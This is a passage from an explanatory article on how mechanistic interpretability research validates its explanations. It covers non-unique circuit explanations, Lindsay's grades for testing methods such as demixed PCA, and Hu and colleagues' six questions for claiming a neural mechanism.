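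The team acknowledges that toy networks that compute XOR are very unlike language models, but says that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. However, networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations for each gate, at least up to four gates. A language model has to do many things with the same weights, so it may also have fewer alternative explanations. The experiments are too small to show whether this effect would be enough to make the problem disappear.

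Researchers disagree about how much uniqueness matters. Méloux and colleagues consider it reasonable to say that if the aim is to predict and control a network, any explanation that does so is good enough. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues instead that a network has one true explanation. It distinguishes between an explanation that gives the same outputs as the network and one whose intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. In the network of two copies, the explanation based on A alone fails the stricter standard because it sets B to zero, while in the real network B is 1 whenever X is 1.

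*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that even someone who believes in one true explanation needs evidence that singles it out. If the evidence fits several explanations, the paper recommends reporting all of them. It also distinguishes two causes of this ambiguity, which have different remedies. When researchers use probes and sparse autoencoders, many formulas fit the same activations, as with the interchangeable "hallucination neurons", and restricting the permitted formulas helps. Lesions and circuit searches are ambiguous because the network has several routes to the same output, and more specific interventions help.

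### Predicting the result of a new experiment

An explanation should also predict the result of an experiment that nobody has tried yet. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) blamed misleading conclusions about saliency maps and single neurons on too much trust in intuition, and urged researchers to turn their intuitions into hypotheses that an experiment could refute. Lindsay turned this idea into a way of grading methods. In *Testing methods of neural systems understanding*, Lindsay and Bau (2023) also argue for testing neuroscientists' tools on artificial networks.

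Lindsay illustrates her procedure with a network that recognises handwritten digits in images with different types of noise, such as blur or speckles. The method under test is demixed principal component analysis, which searches for directions in the network's activity that depend on the digit or on the type of noise, but not on both. For each direction, it splits the average activity into parts:

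activity = overall average + effect of digit + effect of noise type + interaction

Suppose that the activity along one direction is as follows.

| | Blurred | Speckled |
|---|---|---|
| Digit 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Digit 8 | 1 | 3 |

The overall average activity is 4. The digit moves the activity up or down by 2, and the noise type moves it up or down by 1, with no interaction between them. The digit therefore accounts for 2²/(2² + 1²), or 80%, of the variance, and the noise type for 20%. This direction is still mixed, because the digit would account for close to 100% of the variance along a clean digit direction.

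Lindsay distinguishes four grades of outcome. The descriptions in the right-hand column apply them to this example.

| Grade | What it would look like here |
|---|---|
| Null or uninterpretable | Every direction mixes digit and noise type |
| Interpretable, but too vague to act on | Some directions lean towards one or the other, but not clearly enough to choose one to remove |
| Actionable | Clean directions for noise type, which the researcher can remove from the activity |
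| Confirmed | The researcher removes them and the network recognises digits better, as predicted |

If the experiment fails, the method has produced a clear but wrong explanation and stays at the third grade. Lindsay recommends choosing the methods and networks in advance and publishing every result. Otherwise researchers would see only the successes and overestimate the method.

However, her prediction can fail even if the method has separated digit and noise correctly. Removing the noise directions will change nothing if they already have no effect on the later layers, and it will make recognition worse if those layers use the noise type to correct for blur. A more specific test would be to shift the activity along the digit direction from the value for 3 to the value for 8. The network should then classify a picture of a 3 as an 8, whatever the type of noise, which few rival explanations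 would predict.

The grades also depend on what the researcher chooses to predict. The false belief that some transistors are specific to one game could have received the highest grade, because it correctly predicts that some lesions stop only one game. To be a good test, a prediction must be likely to fail if the explanation is wrong.

### Six questions about a mechanism

Hu and colleagues try to set out what a researcher who has found a pattern must show before claiming a mechanism. They give five principles and one rule about measurement that applies throughout. The table matches each of these with an error or limitation described earlier that following it could have exposed.

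| Rule or principle | Question for the researcher | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | How much does the result depend on how I measured it? | Mishra's ranking of attention heads, which changed with the choice of tokens |
| Object of explanation | Is a unit the right thing to study, or a direction, a circuit or a population? | Oskin's distinction between function words and content words, which hardly depended on any one unit |
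| Information used | Does the rest of the system use this information? | Transistors tuned to brightness |
| Causal role | What operation does this part perform? | Transistors that stop only Donkey Kong |
| Organisation | How do the parts depend on each other? | Backup parts that seem useless when lesioned one at a time |
| Invariance | What stays the same in other conditions or other networks? | "Hallucination neurons" that differed between sets of questions |

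The measurement rule applies to interventions as well as recordings. Hu and colleagues cite work showing that the results of activation patching can depend on how the researcher corrupts the input and scores the output.

Research on human vision supports the distinction between information a system contains and information it uses. Researchers can tell from scans of many parts of the visual system what category of object a person is looking at, but only some of these signals predict how the person will categorise it. Language models likewise encode grammatical properties that their task does not require. In both cases a probe would find the information, but a researcher would need a further experiment to find out whether the system uses it.

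For organisation, the paper describes a 2016 experiment by Nuo Li and co-workers on a region at the front of the mouse brain that helps plan movements. The mice had to wait before moving, and during the wait, activity on both sides of the brain predicted the coming movement. Each side might have kept the plan by itself, held a separate copy, or needed the other. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but soon returned to the pattern for the planned movement. When they silenced both sides, the pattern did not return before the wait ended. The results suggest that either side can keep the plan and that the connection between them lets one restore the other, which lesions of one side alone could not have shown.

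The paper's example of invariance comes from language models, where the algorithm a circuit follows can stay much the same during training and across model sizes, even when different components carry it out. If so, the algorithm is a better thing to explain than the particular attention heads. Hu and colleagues therefore advise reconsidering what to explain after each round of experiments, and they do not expect a single study to answer every question.

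The paper argues from published cases and does not test whether researchers who follow the principles make fewer mistakes. Some principles require knowledge researchers may not have. For example, nobody can work out the role of a "Donkey Kong transistor" without first thinking of a rival explanation. The principle of invariance is easier to apply because it only requires running more programs with the same transistor disabled.
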